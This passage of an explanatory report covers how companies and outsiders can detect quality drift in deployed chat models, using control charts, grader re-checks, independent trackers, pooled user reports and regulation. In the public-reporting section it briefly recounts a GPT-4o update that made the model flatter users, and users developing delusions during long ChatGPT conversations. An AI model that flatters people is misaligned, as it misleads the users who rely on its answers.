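Graded samples of real traffic cover requests that the fixed questions leave out. A company can decide when a change in either measure deserves attention by using a control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. The chart has a centre line at the normal failure rate and limits three standard errors above and below it. With 1,000 graded answers a day and a normal rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points and the upper limit is about 7.1%. Chance alone would push the rate above that limit roughly once a year.

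Such a chart is slow to pick up small changes. If the failure rate rises to 6%, a daily figure will take about 12 days on average to cross the limit. A cumulative sum chart, which adds up small excesses from day to day, is faster. In this example, the software would subtract 5.35 percentage points from each day's rate and add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. An alarm set at a total of 3.45 points would go off after about six days on average, with no more false alarms than the daily chart.

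These calculations assume that the rate varies only because of sampling, but real rates also drift from week to week, as OpenAI's replay study found. A company should therefore base its limits on the variation it has seen in a stable period, including weekends and holidays.

Alarms for subgroups, such as a single language, server group or software version, use the same method. If each of 100 subgroups had about one false alarm a year, staff would get roughly two a week. Grading a new sample from the flagged subgroup before calling an engineer would rule out nearly all of these. The company also needs a dated list of every change to servers, prompts and settings, so that staff can see what changed just before an alarm.

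The grader can change too, especially if it is a language model that its developer updates. In the example with 5% failures, an increase in the grader's false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.4% would raise the share of flagged answers by 0.38 points, more than the 0.32 points from the routing fault. To tell the two causes apart, the company can keep several thousand old answers with human grades and have the grader mark them again at regular intervals. Because the answers stay the same, a lasting shift in their grades must come from the grader.

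### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT's drift

Researchers have tested chat models repeatedly almost since ChatGPT was released. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a collection of ChatGPT's answers to fixed questions from 21 benchmarks, gathered daily and monthly. A better-known study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

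The most famous result in the first version of the study was that GPT-4's accuracy on 500 prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated these figures. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made the model worse to save money, and they took the study as proof.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model's behaviour can change while its abilities stay the same. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. When they tried 500 composite numbers without small factors, they found that neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime, since the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite".

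Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The 84% still isn't good evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes in March. About two thirds of the composite numbers in the range they used end in an even digit or a 5. A model that labelled those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%.

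The programming test had a similar problem. It counted an answer as correct only if the whole reply ran as a program, and the June version of GPT-4 had begun adding text around its code, so the score fell because of the change in format. With the extra text removed, more of the June programs worked than of the March programs.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a change in behavior can hurt users as much as a loss of ability would. Chen and colleagues had told GPT-4 to reason step by step, but the June version often gave only an answer, and the average reply on the prime numbers shrank from 638 characters to 4. Software that passes a model's reply straight to another program can break when the reply contains an extra line. A useful monitor should score correctness and format separately, because a developer would fix them in different ways.

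### Trackers and audits run by outsiders

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem encouraged outsiders to run their own daily tests. The company MarginLab's tracker runs the current version of Claude Code on part of SWE-bench Pro and checks for statistically significant drops in performance, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Because the tracker tests the product and not the API, it can detect changes in Claude Code's instructions and default settings.

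Such trackers produce noisy results. If one runs 50 tasks a day and the agent solves 54% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points for a day, 5 for a week and 2.5 for a month. Repeating the same tasks makes the true margin somewhat smaller, because some tasks nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. But the brevity instruction of April 2026 lasted only four days, and a tracker of this size would probably still have missed a 3% drop in that time. It would also miss the reasoning bug if it ran without pausing for an hour during any task.

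In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports results from another tracker based on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Code solved about 54% of the tasks with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7. For Codex, three successive models scored about 58%, 54% and 56%. These results are useful evidence about launch claims because they come from the products people use. But OpenAI has found faults in the benchmark's tests, which may hide some of the progress.

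Brown also reports that Claude Code recently declined to 52% on a single day, with p < 0.05. In 95 days of testing, about five days should cross that threshold by chance. Brown rightly advises readers to ignore one bad day and watch for a bad week, but gives no average for that week. Brown sells a service for switching between models, and so benefits if customers worry about any one of them.

For chat products, Wang and colleagues have open-sourced the tool they used at Stanford to compare chat windows with APIs. It opens a new browser profile for each trial, selects the model, types the question and saves the reply. They also used a shortened version of six benchmarks, which makes frequent testing more affordable by replacing 28,659 questions with 858 informative ones.

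To avoid burdening the companies, the researchers limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, or 1,200 a day. Collecting 59,000 answers at that rate would take an outsider about seven weeks, longer than the routing fault lasted. But a fault that stayed at 16% would show up within a few hours. The providers' terms of service may also forbid automated use of the chat window, so anyone who runs the tool continuously takes a legal risk.

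Outsiders can show that something is wrong, but even with a clear result they usually need the company's help to find the cause. A drop in performance could come from a new version of the model, a revised system prompt, different routing or a new filter, and Wang and colleagues point out that neither the API nor the chat window gives access to these layers separately.

### Pooling the public's reports

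Trackers test only tasks chosen in advance, so they can miss faults that users run into. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for collecting reports of these faults. People report problems with a particular AI product, and an organisation pools the reports and looks for patterns. The organisation decides in advance which patterns will lead to action.

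Their model is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, since some people would have fallen ill anyway. Investigators therefore look for conditions that occur more often than expected after a particular vaccine. For the COVID-19 vaccines, analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk of heart inflammation was concentrated in younger men.

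Incident databases list events, often from the news, that involve many unrelated systems. Schemes that pay people to find flaws usually treat each flaw as a separate repair. Social media pools complaints to some extent, because posts about a shared problem spread. That helped when an update made GPT-4o flatter users, since the problem affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. Dai and colleagues contrast this case with Reddit posts about people who had developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. Those stories reached national magazines, but at the time of writing OpenAI had announced no comparable response.

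The main difficulty, as with ratings, is that some people report more readily than others. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 reports, and 45 are from people who write in Tamil, who make up 2% of users. If all users had the same problems and reported them equally often, about 20 reports would come from this group, and chance would be very unlikely to produce 45. But Tamil writers may be twice as likely to report a given problem. In that case, about 40 reports would be expected even if they had no more problems than other users, and chance would produce 45 or more about one time in four. With 55 reports, the evidence that Tamil writers have more problems would be much stronger.

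An earlier method by Dai and others accounts for differences in reporting rates between groups by assuming a limit on how large those differences are. The conclusion depends on that limit, so the organisation should justify it with data, such as a survey of randomly chosen users.

What a reporting system can achieve depends on who runs it. A developer can link reports to server records and repair the fault, but it may ignore unwelcome findings. A hospital that uses an AI note-taker can collect its doctors' corrections and press the supplier for changes. A charity or government agency is more independent, but may see only the reports. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public system of this kind for AI is in mainstream use, so the value of such systems for finding faults in chat products is still untested.

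Comparing user reports per request across servers might have helped with the routing fault of 2025. If misrouted requests failed ten times as often and users reported the same fraction of failures, the affected servers would have had ten times as many reports per request. Anthropic could have counted these reports without reading any conversations.

### What privacy rules hide

Anthropic restricts when engineers can look at conversations, particularly ones that users have not reported as feedback. This protects customers, but in 2025 it also kept engineers from examining the failures they needed to reproduce. Clio's clusters wouldn't have shown individual failures either.

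A company that builds a product on someone else's model can see what its customers do but not what changed on the developer's servers, while the developer may know about the change but not what the customers were trying to do. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, cite research on the obstacles to combining this information. Activity records may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing them. Even with names removed, the times and details of someone's requests can identify them.

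Outsiders see even less, because they can test the product with their own questions or replay public conversations but can't sample its actual traffic. Companies may also keep even harmless technical details private as trade secrets. They could publish some facts with little risk to users, such as the date of each change to the system prompt or the daily score on a fixed set of questions. These would help outsiders tell a new fault from ordinary noise.

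### Legal duties and missing standards

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they go on the market. Providers must have a written plan and collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions, but wide use alone does not make a general chatbot high-risk.

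The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those that are part of already regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so the timing now depends on the outcome of that proposal. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025. Rao and colleagues note that in the United States, a White House budget office memo, M-25-21, refers to continuous monitoring for federal agencies. None of these rules requires a developer to show that a new chat model is better for its users than the old one.

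Rao and colleagues' report for NIST draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists difficulties that the papers described or the participants raised, so it doesn't measure how common each one is.

The most basic problem is the lack of agreed standards for what to monitor and how. Participants also wanted better ways to compare models, define normal performance and decide how large a deviation should trigger a review. Correct answers to check a model's output against are often expensive, late or unavailable. Companies also have trouble detecting gradual changes and combining records from many servers. Doing these two things well would have made Anthropic's routing fault easier to find.

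One participant said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, which produces the same bias as voluntary ratings. Others reported that companies have little reason to share information about failures, and that customers may not want to pay for monitoring. Several of these gaps are technical, but a company could do more with existing methods if it had a reason to pay for the work. Some participants were also unsure what their organisations should do when a monitor finds a problem. An alarm is of little use unless someone is responsible for investigating it and has the authority to undo the change.
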